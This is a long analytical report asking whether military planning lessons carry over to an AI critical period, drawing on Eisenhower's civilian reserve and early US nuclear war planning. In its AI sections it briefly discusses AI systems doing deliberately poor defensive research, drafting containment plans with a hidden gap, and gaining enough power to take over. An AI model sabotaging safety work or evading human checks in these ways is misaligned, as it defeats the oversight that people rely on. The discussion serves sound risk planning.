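# How Far Military Planning Lessons Apply to an AI Critical Period

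## What the maxim says and what an AI critical period is

US President Dwight D. Eisenhower made the military saying "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" famous in 1957. The saying means that an organisation's emergency plan will not fit the emergency that comes, but the organisation should plan anyway because planning prepares people to act. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the saying. Many of them expect a short and dangerous time, the AI critical period, when AI systems take over most AI research and a few companies and governments have to make very important decisions quickly.

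An army planning for war has professional planning staffs, methods tested in earlier wars, a chain of command and usually a known enemy. A company or government in an AI emergency may have none of these. Whether the maxim also holds for them depends on why it held for armies.

### Eisenhower's speech

Eisenhower spoke on 14 November 1957 to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of civilian executives whom the government could call up in an emergency. He had given a radio and television address on "Our Future Security" the day before, according to the American Presidency Project's *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, a dated list of presidential documents. The Public Papers of the Presidents contains the official text of the 14 November speech, and Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) reprints the famous passage, which begins with a story about maps.

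Before the United States entered the First World War, officers at the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, did their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne. Reformers thought it silly for Americans to study ground so far from home, and had the college switch to places where the Army "just might fight a battle", among them Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne.

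According to the Eisenhower Library's text, Eisenhower told the story "to illustrate the truth of the statement I heard long ago in the ...". He argued that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. When one comes, planners should take their plans off the shelf, "throw them out the window" and begin again. But people who have not planned cannot begin, "intelligently at least". He said the reason to plan is to stay "steeped in the character of the problem" that one may someday have to solve.

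The map story supports only half of the maxim. It shows that professionals guessed wrong about where they would fight, and even threw out the right maps to make room for the wrong ones. It does not show that exercises on the fields of Gettysburg made anyone a better officer in the Champagne, and the maxim holds only if something like that is true. Eisenhower based his claim about the value of planning on his own experience and the Army's.

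Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* traces the maxim to a letter that Eisenhower wrote to an American diplomat in 1950, in which he credited "a very successful soldier" with the remark that "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." This older wording is narrower. It applies only to plans made before people know which war they will fight, and leaves open whether a plan made during a war, against a known enemy, is worth having.

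Doubt about plans is older. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, had already made his remark about first contact with the enemy when a war correspondent for the London *Daily News* wrote in 1877 that plans are worthless "when the fighting is once begun". Winston Churchill came closer to making both of Eisenhower's points when he praised generals "who arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans". Another common version of Eisenhower's remark, with "useless" and "indispensable", goes back to Richard Nixon, who attributed it to Eisenhower in 1962, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Dwight David Eisenhower*.

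### Two claims and five products

The maxim joins two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the particular plan will fail, in the sense that the people responding to the emergency will drop it or rewrite most of it. The second is that making the plan is still valuable. A government that follows its plan page by page with good results is a counterexample to the first claim. A government that planned for years and then did no better than a neighbour that had never planned is evidence against the second.

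Eisenhower's argument that plans are worthless depends heavily on his definition of an emergency. If only unexpected events count as emergencies, plans will of course not fit them. But most crises are partly expected. A fire brigade does not know which house will burn, but its plan for a house fire usually works.

A city planner with many years in military planning, who reposted the Quote Investigator article on a blog, called the phrase "catchy, but inaccurate". The planner wrote that armed forces keep contingency plans for virtually everything, test them in exercises with allies and other government departments, and revise them afterwards. Such plans were the basis for successful campaigns in both major American wars in Iraq, but the occupation went badly, with poor planning, poor execution or both. This is one practitioner's judgement, unsupported by documents. It is still a useful warning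 that a plan can be partly wrong without being worthless, as when it has the wrong date but the right ports.

The claim that planning is "everything" needs to be more specific, because nobody can check for "everything" after a crisis. Five kinds of things remain when a plan is discarded, and this report calls them the products of planning. Suppose a river town has written a plan for a spring flood, but the flood comes in October, when a dam breaks upstream.

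- Knowledge of the problem: the town's engineers know which streets go under first, and which pumping station stops when they do.
- Settled responsibilities and legal powers: the council has already passed the by-law that lets the mayor order an evacuation, and nobody disputes whose job it is.
- Working relationships: the fire chief has the dam operator's private number, and the operator picks up.
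- Capabilities already built: there are boats in the shed.
- Practised decisions: in an exercise the mayor once had to choose between closing the only bridge early and keeping it open for ambulances, and does not meet that choice for the first time at three in the morning.

The plan was wrong about the season and the cause, but all five assets are still useful. Some last longer than others, since engineers retire and boats rot, while the by-law stays in force until somebody repeals it. A fair test of the maxim should count only assets that the planning produced. If the town has boats because its people fish, the boats are not evidence for planning.

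### The AI critical period

The AI critical period, also called crunch time, is the months or years just before and during the arrival of AI that can do most AI research itself, when decisions are unusually consequential and rushed. Eli Tyre's 2021 essay *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* starts from a view about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. On this view, most of the useful work would happen in the last few years or months before very powerful AI, because only then could researchers see what kind of system they had to deal with. Tyre reasoned that, if this was right, the main job in 2021 was to equip the people who would do that work. Eisenhower had similarly told his civilian reservists to focus on preparing people because the details could not be known in advance.

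Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described a more definite beginning for the period in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast 80,000 Hours. The period starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading AI company. After that, progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. By default, Cotra pictures about twelve months between that point and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. The systems at the start of those months might not be very dangerous themselves, but more dangerous ones could soon follow.

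Cotra would use the interval to move as much AI labour as possible from making better AI to protecting people from it. The AI systems would work on aligning the next generation, find and patch software flaws before attackers did, speed up defences against engineered disease, and help governments reach compromises. This plan depends on the interval lasting at least six months or so and on people noticing it coming. If AI went from general competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, nobody would have time to carry out any plan. The early systems also have to be good at something besides AI research to be of any help.

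An army usually knows when a war has started, but a government could be some way into an AI critical period without knowing it. Benchmark scores may not reveal the change, because they level off as systems master each test and because companies publish them when they release a product, which can be long after they start using the system internally. The best evidence would be a measured speed-up in a company's own research, but that information is commercially sensitive.

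Cotra's account also affects which products of planning are worth making early. If AI can do much of the research when the time comes, results may be easy to produce then. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment will still be slow, and Cotra suggested that people specialise now in the tasks that AI is likely to be worst at later. Money is useful in almost any scenario. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries at the time of the interview, and Cotra could imagine most of it buying AI labour within a few years. Cotra still thought twelve months was "just not enough time" and that the best course would be to pause at the brink.

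Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI would probably become better than any human expert at every task that can be done remotely on a computer. On a New York panel the year before, about seven of ten speakers thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can by 2030, but Cotra was not one of them.

### A plan for an imaginary company

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* about the lack of detailed public plans for the case in which AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. Later that month, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) set out such a plan for an imaginary company, Magma. Magma's only aim is to prevent catastrophes on the scale of a takeover, whether by AI systems or by the people who control them. Its AI is within a few months of the most advanced.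 It expects AI research to be automated within three years, and thinks vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year.

Clymer sees three ways for Magma's role to end. It can hand its research to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff. It can join its rivals in a pause of more than about four months, which Clymer prefers. Or it can stop alone and let others overtake it, which would free its resources for safety work and show that it meant its warnings.

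Until AI speeds up AI software research about threefold, Magma builds more capable AI nearly as fast as it can and rejects any safety measure that would slow it down meaningfully, for example by 5%. During this period, it spends most of its safety budget on preparing for future systems, since Clymer thinks the extreme risks from present ones are low. Most of that preparation goes toward raising awareness of the danger, very strong security, and getting ready to use AI systems for safety research. This last kind of preparation matters because if AI help makes research ten times faster for eight months, the company could make about six years of progress in that time, but it will waste much of it if it has not worked out how to check the results. Clymer offers only tentative advice for the period after the threefold speed-up.

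Clymer calls this a rough playbook that nobody could follow exactly, and as a disclaimer quotes the version of Eisenhower's maxim that calls plans "useless" and planning "indispensable". The essay then addresses a popular objection that, because predicting the future is hard, AI companies might do better to improve safety step by step than to fool themselves about distant outcomes. Clymer grants that planning is difficult but answers that it may still be necessary, because extreme risks can be hard to see coming and much of the work against them "has to begin years in advance".

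Eisenhower valued planning for its effect on the planners, which remains even if every forecast in the plan is wrong. Clymer values it for the lead time it provides, which helps only if the plan is right about something. One of Magma's projects, for example, is to persuade chip makers to build security features into their hardware and then to harden them against attack. If thieves use another route, Magma's engineers will have learned a good deal, but the years and money spent on the project will be gone. Clymer's argument therefore holds only if the maxim's claim about plans is partly false.

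The rule about speed is even more vulnerable to error, because it depends on a forecast that systems short of the threefold mark carry little extreme risk and on a judgement that rivals would not slow down if Magma did. A company that has raced ahead for two years because of that forecast cannot undo the racing if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

*AI Risk Agility Plans v0.1*, a short essay that opens with Eisenhower's sentence, notes that many governments say they want to be agile and urges them to design mechanisms that would make them so. It leaves the choice of mechanisms to them, comparing the task to homework, where "a lot is lost if you just copy someone else's answer". That is right about knowledge of the problem and practice in making decisions, which exist only in the people who did the work. It is less obviously right about legal powers, since one country can copy another's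 emergency statute and have a perfectly good law.

### Four differences from war

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a plan by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It asks what it would take for the AI transition to rank with the American Revolution and D-Day among America's finest hours. D-Day is a demanding comparison. Allied officers planned the landings full-time for more than a year under a single supreme commander. They used methods tested in earlier landings in North Africa and Italy, and they faced an army they had been fighting since early in the war.

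The first thing an AI crisis may lack is a planning staff, people whose full-time job is to prepare for operations that may never happen. Armies spend years training such people, and Eisenhower was trained this way. AI companies employ many people who work on safety, but planning for a crisis is a separate job, and Clymer's impression in early 2025 was that very few people at the companies were explicitly doing it. A company without a planning staff can still have a plan, but it may have nobody who knows the problem well.

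Doctrine is an organisation's agreed, taught methods, revised in the light of experience. Wars recur, so armies can compare what they taught with what happened. But in *Developing Strategists*, a study of Eisenhower and the Army War College between the world wars, Bruscino complains that military reformers all too often ignore past experience. Nobody has been through an AI critical period, so there is no experience of one to learn from. Cotra compared AI safety research to building a plane while flying it.

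Command is recognised authority to order everyone involved in a response to act. Eisenhower said in 1954 that Army regulations give the commander of a regiment the power to "compel unified action", which he distinguished from leadership, or getting people to act because they want to. Even armies have to set up command in advance. As president, Eisenhower complained that the lines of command "meander" through the Defense Department, asked Congress to remove legal barriers, and wanted one officer, from any service, to command all the forces in each strategic area. The leading AI companies are rivals and are not all in one country. Magma can try to agree with the others in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, but it cannot order one. If it slows down alone, as Cotra pointed out, a company behind it could catch up.

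Of the differences between war and an AI crisis, the enemy has the least predictable effect. A known enemy disrupts plans, since, as Churchill put it, "the other fellow interferes all the time", but planners can also study him. In an AI crisis the danger might come from a thief, a hostile state, a careless company or an AI system that nobody is directing, and establishing who or what caused an incident may take longer than the incident itself. Cotra added that if the AI systems doing the defensive research have aims of their own, they have a reason to do it badly, and the planners would then be relying on an enemy for their defence. The absence of an enemy can also help. The city planner who disputed the maxim observed that city plans are far more static and predictable than military ones, because cities have "no enemy out to destroy us". If the danger is an accident, a written plan might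 last longer than Eisenhower would have expected.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from war may still apply to AI despite the many differences between the two, because most differences don't affect whether a lesson applies. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), separated two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the cases. For example, an army and an AI company both have budgets, deadlines and secrets. Vertical relations link causes to effects within one case, as when an order makes a unit move. On Hesse's account, a long list of likenesses proves little unless the same causal link could hold in both cases.

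Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), made the requirement stricter. Anyone arguing from an analogy has to state the connection that holds in the familiar case and have reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one. A known difference between the cases defeats the argument if it breaks that connection, but not if it has no bearing on it. By this test, a lesson from war transfers if the mechanism that made it true still works despite the difference.

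One lesson of military planning is to assign tasks before the crisis. A contingency plan names the division that will hold a certain port, which saves days because the division can go as soon as the order comes. A similar plan for the AI critical period might call for each of five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to turn half its computing power over to defensive work on the day that automated AI research begins. But assigning a task in advance saves time only if somebody can enforce the assignment, as a military commander can. Without that power the plan is a request, and each company has a reason to refuse it while the others go on building, so the lesson does not apply as it stands. It would apply if a statute or a binding contract supplied the authority in advance, and the main task before the crisis would then be to put that statute or contract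 in place.

The advice that people who will have to work together should meet beforehand applies better to an AI critical period, although no one is in command there either. People answer faster when they know the caller, even if the caller doesn't outrank them.

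## A reserve of civilian planners: the programme Eisenhower was addressing

The members of the National Defense Executive Reserve, who heard Eisenhower's speech in 1957, were volunteers with other jobs, not a planning staff. His maxim therefore applied outside the professional military from the day it became famous. The reserve's later history shows what happened to emergency planning when hardly anyone did it as their job.

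### How the reserve worked

In both world wars the US government brought business executives to Washington to organise war production, often for little or no pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a guide to the law behind the programme, this experience inspired the reserve, through which the government would find and train such executives before the next war.

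In *Executive Order 10660*, Eisenhower (1956) told the Office of Defense Mobilization to run the programme and allowed other agencies to form their own units. Members would come from the civilian economy and government and train for executive posts in federal agencies. Until an emergency came, they could only train and could not act or advise on any matter before an agency. On that condition, the order exempted them from several conflict-of-interest laws. The exemption did not cover members who had been called up, which later caused a great deal of trouble.

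The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) inherited the programme in 1979. FEMA's *National Defense Executive Reserve Guidance* (1994), a proposed rule, describes most fully how the agency meant a unit to work. A candidate needed an employer's written consent and had to be eligible for a Secret clearance. Members would serve unpaid for five years at a time, train at least once a year, and report "without delay" for full-time government work when called. Each would have a job description and a place on an emergency organisation chart. Military reservists could not join, presumably because the same emergency would call them to military duty.

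To activate a unit, the head of the agency would declare in writing that an emergency existed and that the agency needed the unit. The agency would have to notify the president's national security adviser at least 72 hours ahead and get approval. A 2012 executive order made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the written declaration.

### What the auditors found in 1983

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 1978 and 1982 that the programme was not very effective. GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) examined whether FEMA had revived it. FEMA wanted 10,000 members, but membership had fallen from 2,492 in 1979 to 1,954 in 1982. A recruiting campaign in late 1982 drew as many as 2,000 responses, but by February 1983 none of the respondents had become members.

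Many of the 1,954 were members in name only. Of the 15 units, five were fully operational. Seven had worked out where their members should report in an emergency, and only four had also given them specific jobs. Three units held regular annual training at regional meetings, which about half the invited members or fewer attended. The meetings sound worthwhile. Members of the Transportation Department's main unit, for example, worked through detailed emergency scenarios. But the meetings lasted only one and a half to two and a half days, so even diligent reservists got little practice each year.

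The agencies together spent about $1.1 million on the programme in 1982, or less than $600 per member. Nearly all of it went to the salaries of the officials who ran the programme. Reservists or their companies paid the costs of attending training. FEMA's central register was inaccurate. It listed 242 members for the Transportation Department, which itself counted 435. No other agency kept its records in a form that might survive a nuclear war.

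Part of the problem was that FEMA could encourage other agencies to take part but could not order them to, and the State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies had no units. The rest looks like ordinary neglect. The reserve was not the main job of most of the people involved, and an unused roster goes out of date without anyone noticing.

### Why the oil industry never formed a unit

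The Department of Energy had wanted a petroleum unit since the early 1980s. In 1989 the Secretary of Energy asked the National Petroleum Council, a committee of oil and gas executives that advises the department, to design one. The council's *Industry Assistance to Government* (1991) proposed a unit of 45 people, of whom as few as ten might be needed at first. It also explained why the unit could not work under existing law.

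The conflict-of-interest rules were the main obstacle. Reservists called into the department would have to cut ties with their companies, might have to sell all their energy shares, and would face limits on their work afterwards. Those in junior posts might be able to keep their company salaries, but only if they made no policy. The director and deputy director had to make policy, so they would need to become government-paid officials and sell their holdings unless the Secretary granted a waiver. Another law barred reservists from taking part in matters that directly affected their employers. Without case-by-case waivers, people "called to duty for their industry expertise" therefore could not use it on the questions where it mattered most.

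Antitrust law made even the training awkward, because it involved practising joint decisions, one of the products of planning. The council advised organisers to use invented data in exercises. It also advised them to warn participants that they could come under antitrust scrutiny if their companies later behaved in ways that resembled an anti-competitive response worked out in an exercise.

The council's members would have gained from looser rules, and its plan shows how planners' interests can shape a plan without anyone making a corrupt decision. The council wanted the government to rely on the market as far as possible, so it deliberately recommended a unit too small to run schemes like the price controls and allocation of the 1970s. That may have been good economics, but if the government had adopted the plan, the oil industry would have decided in advance how much the government could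 intervene in an emergency.

### Whether anyone ever activated it

The reserve seems never to have been activated. GAO recorded no activation in its 1983 review, and the Congressional Research Service mentions none in its account of the programme.

The reserve might have helped in some emergencies. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Energy Secretary telephoned company contacts and called in small groups of executives for advice. The National Petroleum Council thought that a Gulf war that halved the region's oil exports would also require the reserve, but the reserve had no petroleum unit. Legal powers are among the more durable products of planning, but only if the law granting them has no expiry date. Most of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on which the reserve rests, expired in October 1990, during the crisis, and Congress did not restore it until the following August.

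During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA used the Defense Production Act to obtain and distribute medical supplies. FEMA later acknowledged that it might not have had enough properly trained staff for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The reserve was meant to supply trained people in such an emergency.

Nobody called the reservists up, so their history cannot show whether training would have made them better officials in a crisis. But it is relevant to Eisenhower's assumption that people will keep planning once persuaded of its value, because the reserve's paperwork continued after its members' involvement had ended.

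### The reserve in 2026

After the Cold War the government decided to rely on the market for what it would need in a war. The national mobilisation programmes closed in 1992, according to FEMA's testimony to a House subcommittee (Spishak, 2024, *Statement of Cynthia Spishak*). The reserve remained in law, and FEMA was still drafting rules for it in 1994. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Executive Reserve* (2021) replaced a 2007 instruction on how to run the Pentagon's part of the programme. But no agency had an active unit in 2023.

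The Pentagon is now recruiting for the reserve. The Department of War's web page *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)* invites senior civilian experts to express interest through a contact form, and describes members as "on call" for emergencies. The office responsible for the reserve is mainly concerned with reviving the defence industry.

Congress may go further. *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (Nunn, 2025), a draft bill by an Iowa congressman, would have the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security each form a unit. Only the president could activate the reserve, after declaring a national emergency. Reservists would have a right to return to their old jobs, and the government would set up controls on conflicts of interest before any emergency. A larger bill to renew the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688, also provides for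 units in the three departments. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but as of August it had no counterpart in the Senate.

### Who plans for an AI crisis

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute are their governments' specialist AI bodies. Both mainly test AI models and study their risks. This work produces knowledge of the problem but is different from emergency planning, so counting all their staff would overstate the number of people preparing for an emergency. The same applies to safety teams at frontier developers.

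The reserve had 1,954 members, but a headcount is a poor measure of readiness. GAO got a truer picture by asking whether members had an assigned job, knew where to report and had trained recently. A government could quickly ask its own AI staff the same questions. As a rough comparison for the results, the oil executives thought 45 posts in the proposed petroleum unit were enough to help manage one industry in wartime under a light-handed policy. Those posts would have been part-time until the emergency, whereas the officers who drew up the first US nuclear war plan worked on it full-time.

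H.R. 7688 would add a subcommittee on emerging technologies, including AI, to the committee that oversees the Defense Production Act. The subcommittee would study how these technologies affect activities essential to national defence, and its work could cover an AI emergency. But much of its brief concerns using technology to save resources and fill gaps in supply chains, and this is the part on which the new reserve units would report to it. On that reading, planners would use AI as a tool, but nobody would be assigned to plan for an AI emergency.

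### Borrowing people from AI companies

A government short of AI planners could recruit a reserve from AI companies. Their staff know how the systems work, which outsiders can learn only partly and late. They also know whom to call inside the company, and reservists who had trained with government officials would already know those officials too.

The oil industry's difficulties would be worse in AI. The oil industry had many companies, and the National Petroleum Council planned to spread the posts among them. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so almost any serious decision in a crisis, such as whether to halt a training run or restrict a model, would directly help or hurt a reservist's employer. Reservists who had to stand aside from all such decisions would have little to do. But if they took part, an employee of a company under investigation might help decide what happens to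 it, perhaps with most of their savings in its shares.

An AI company would also want to keep its best people at work during the critical period. Under FEMA's proposed rule, an employer had to consent before an employee could join the reserve, and members could declare themselves unavailable. The reserve might therefore consist of the people the company could most easily spare, which would make it less useful. Former employees and academics would be easier to recruit and could sell their shares in advance, but the field moves so fast that their knowledge would soon be out of date.

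These objections are weaker against a more modest arrangement. Under the first of the oil council's three proposals, each company would name an emergency contact whom officials could telephone for facts. This raised no conflict-of-interest problem and little antitrust risk, because the contact made no decisions for the government and spoke to officials one to one. The council noticed that the existing list was "somewhat dated" and suggested that officials call each contact at least every six months. AI companies could supply such contacts now and lend staff to train the government's own planners, while officials with no stake in the outcome kept the power to decide.

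Contacts of this kind cannot produce a joint plan, because the companies never talk to each other. The Defense Production Act provides for joint planning through voluntary agreements, which let competitors cooperate on a defence problem with the government's approval and give them a limited defence against antitrust suits. This part of the act does not expire. In 2023 there were only two such agreements, both about shipping. Nunn's draft would require the president to make a new one, for instance on recovering from a catastrophic cyberattack, and to use the reserve in it. The draft would also remove the Federal Trade Commission from the process, which would make agreements quicker to reach but leave one fewer agency watching for collusion. An agreement among frontier developers on how to slow down together might also qualify, if the government could show a threat to national defence.

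### AI systems as planners

A government might not need many human planners if AI could do the work. Cotra expects AI help to be most valuable just before the danger peaks, and planning largely consists of the kind of work AI systems do, such as writing scenarios, finding gaps in a plan and redrawing an organisation chart when the facts change. The oil council took more than a year to deliver its design for a 45-person unit, whereas an AI system could produce a dozen alternatives in a day, fitted to the emergency that had arrived. A detailed plan written years ahead is worth less if AI can quickly write a better one later.

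The slow parts of preparation become relatively more valuable. Nunn's draft allows 270 days after enactment to write the rules for the reserve and another 180 days to form the first units. Nobody would have to attend a training session for about fifteen months, which is longer than Cotra's default guess for the whole AI critical period. Congress can act faster in an emergency, and agencies can beat deadlines, but an AI system cannot vote on a bill, build up trust between two officials over several years, or practise a decision on a minister's behalf. Officials who receive a finished plan overnight still lack the preparation they would have gained by working on it themselves.

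The more serious objection is that the AI systems doing the planning may be the ones people aren't sure they can trust. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra observed that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely more on AI systems as those systems improve. Checking everything the systems produce slows the work down, but without those checks, people may hand the systems enough power to take over.

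Emergency plans are an awkward case of this because a flaw may not show until someone uses the plan. A plan to contain a misbehaving model could leave one route open and still look thorough to a tired official. Planners can reduce the risk by having a rival company's model search for flaws, though models trained in similar ways may have the same faults. They can also have AI systems draft plans early, while the systems are weaker, so that people have time to rehearse the plans and find mistakes.

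Checking does not help if the right response to the crisis is to switch off the suspect systems. A government that had left its planning to those systems would then have no planners when it needed them. So at least one plan has to work without AI, and the people who would carry it out need to have practised it that way, using telephone numbers kept on paper.

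## Planning for a war with no precedent: the first US nuclear war plan

The officers who wrote the first comprehensive US nuclear war plan in 1960 had most of what Eisenhower's reservists lacked. They were a professional planning staff with a clear chain of command, and they knew which countries they would attack. But nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the planners had no tested doctrine for one. The United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but Japan could not strike back in kind, and planners could learn only a limited amount from those two bombings about a war fought with thousands of weapons.

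### The targeting staff in Omaha

Before 1960, several military commands planned their own nuclear strikes. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned about half of them, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned the rest. The commands often chose the same targets, and one command's aircraft could fly into another's explosions. The commanders held conferences to resolve these conflicts, but the conferences could not keep up with the growing number of weapons, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy.

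In August 1960 the Pentagon ordered a Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) and put General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, in charge of writing it. Power's planning staff near Omaha, Nebraska, had 269 people that September and 302 by January. They finished the plan in four months, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The plan took effect in April 1961 as SIOP-62, named after the fiscal year.

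The staff started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many stood close enough together for one weapon to destroy several, so the staff needed only 1,060 aiming points. They then assigned weapons to each point until the calculated chance that at least one would arrive was high enough. They also gave every bomber and missile a timetable, so that no weapon would destroy another on its way. The full force would deliver 3,267 weapons.

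Small increases in the required chance of success could greatly increase the number of weapons needed. If each weapon has an even chance of getting through, two weapons give a 75% chance that at least one arrives, and three give 87.5%. Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75%, but the staff's figures averaged 85%. On these assumptions, the extra ten points would require a third weapon for every target.

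The plan's damage standards required three 80-kiloton weapons for a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, although a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004). In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Phil Walton, a retired missile officer, wrote in a comment on that article that planners had to assign several weapons to an important target because well under half of the early missiles were ready to fire at any time. That explains some of the duplication, but Army and Navy commanders also knew that missiles were unreliable and still thought the plan excessive.

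### What the president could choose

The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on 13 September 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin. The 14 options they described (other documents count 16) differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. With almost no warning, the United States would launch 1,685 weapons, and with 14 hours or more, all 3,267. The president could spare most targets in Eastern Europe, and could in principle order commanders not to attack cities directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned that leaving anything out carried "grave risks", because the later attacks relied on the earlier ones to destroy Soviet defences. Once the order went out, there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan".

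A week earlier Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, had explained why this might matter in Berlin. The Western allies' plans for keeping the road to Berlin open began with small ground actions. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked whether the president would be ready to kill more than half the Soviet population if Soviet troops defeated a three-division allied attack. He sketched an alternative in which 41 low-flying bombers would strike the Soviet Union's main bomber bases and missile sites within about 15 minutes, killing perhaps 500,000 to a million people. He called the sketch crude, and it depended on intelligence that could have been wrong.

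Kaysen also worried about false alarms. If the bombers took off and the president then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. The plan could therefore make officials' judgement worse, because they might refuse to believe that an alarm was false if recalling the bombers seemed too dangerous.

Kennedy's questions for General Power show how little the president could take for granted. One, in Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*, was whether Kennedy could stop the attack if the enemy surrendered. The short record of their meeting on 20 September contains no answer. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied to Kaysen's study in October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". He thought more flexible plans would have to wait until the United States had forces that could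 survive a Soviet attack, because until then it had to use its weapons quickly or lose them. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, this left Kennedy with no nuclear alternative to the massive attack. A few days after Lemnitzer's reply, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the deadline for a settlement on Berlin.

The Berlin crisis supports the maxim's claim that plans are worthless, since SIOP-62 did not fit the crisis. But Eisenhower's advice to throw the plan out the window works only if there is time to make another. The aircraft, crews and timetables all depended on SIOP-62, and the planners who knew them best could not replace it quickly.

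### The revision

Power thought the old instructions were good enough for the next plan. Civilians in the Pentagon disagreed, and at the end of October 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent new instructions to the planners in Omaha. SIOP-63 divided the targets into Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, other military forces outside cities, and a third group that included industry and forces in cities. The president could attack the nuclear forces alone, add the other military targets, or attack everything. He could also spare China or any country in Eastern Europe. Preparing the plan took about eight months because an aircraft might need a different target under each option. SIOP-63 came into force on 1 August 1962.

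The new plan offered less choice than the official history suggests in crediting it with as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. If options competed for the same forces, the instructions told planners to favour the all-out attack. The instructions also demanded a 90% expectation of severe damage to nuclear bases, which again meant several weapons for each. The president's orders might also never arrive. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, who had been Power's deputy, doubted that communications would work under nuclear attack and preferred to trust commanders to do their best with what they had. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) found that presidents did not get limited nuclear options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

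The revision was still real progress, but it depended on outsiders with the power to change the staff's instructions, not only on planning.

### Why planners kept leaving out fire

In an ordinary bombing campaign, aircraft photograph the target after a strike, and any failure to destroy it has to be explained. Nuclear planners never had this evidence because their plan was never carried out. The Joint Chiefs' representatives in Omaha could confirm that SIOP-63 had been drawn up as instructed, but not that its assumptions about the world were correct.

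Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford, found that for decades American planners calculated the damage from a nuclear weapon's blast but left out the damage from the fires it would start. A firestorm would reach two to five times farther than the blast damage, according to *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, an article from her institute, FSI. By leaving out fire, the government underestimated what its weapons would do and built far more warheads than its plans required.

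In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden traces the omission to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who aimed at particular buildings wanted to know what blast would do to those buildings, so the Air Force and its outside experts studied blast, became very good at predicting it, and built the predictions into their routines. They learned much less about fire, and so had no comparable method for including it. Each new plan used the established method and gave planners another reason to improve it. A summary of Eden's book calls the result a "self-reinforcing fallacy". Planners nearly adopted fire predictions in the early 1990s.

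Lack of experience only partly explains why the planners left fire and radiation out of their damage estimates. Hiroshima had burned in a firestorm, and in 1961 the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific all asked for estimates that included both effects, pointing out that the United States could then use fewer weapons. The planners could easily set aside a memo from a rival service, though they could not have ignored the error in a war.

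A hostile review of Eden's account, Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire*, argues that specialists had long known about the effects of fire and that Eden saw a conspiracy where there was none. But if the specialists knew, it is even more striking that their knowledge did not reach the plan. Planners also had a respectable reason to count only blast. Fire depends on weather and on what there is to burn, so an officer who has to be sure of destroying a missile site may prefer not to rely on it. But leaving fire out of an estimate for a president is dangerous, because it makes the attack look less destructive than it would be.

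The staff tried to make up for its lack of experience with war games. In December 1960 Power ordered games to test SIOP-62 and educate the planners, with opposing teams making decisions for each side. The Navy ran its own game and sent the staff the results the following August. Power thought the Navy's assumptions were unrealistic and complained that civilians who had taken part might have compromised the plan. He stopped the staff's team games and had the information from them destroyed. The staff completed only a much more modest computer study, mainly of how many bombers and missiles the enemy would destroy before launch. The Joint Chiefs ordered a fuller game for SIOP-63, but they barred civilian contractors from games of current war plans, which kept out many of the people most likely to question the staff's assumptions.

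### Plans that reassure

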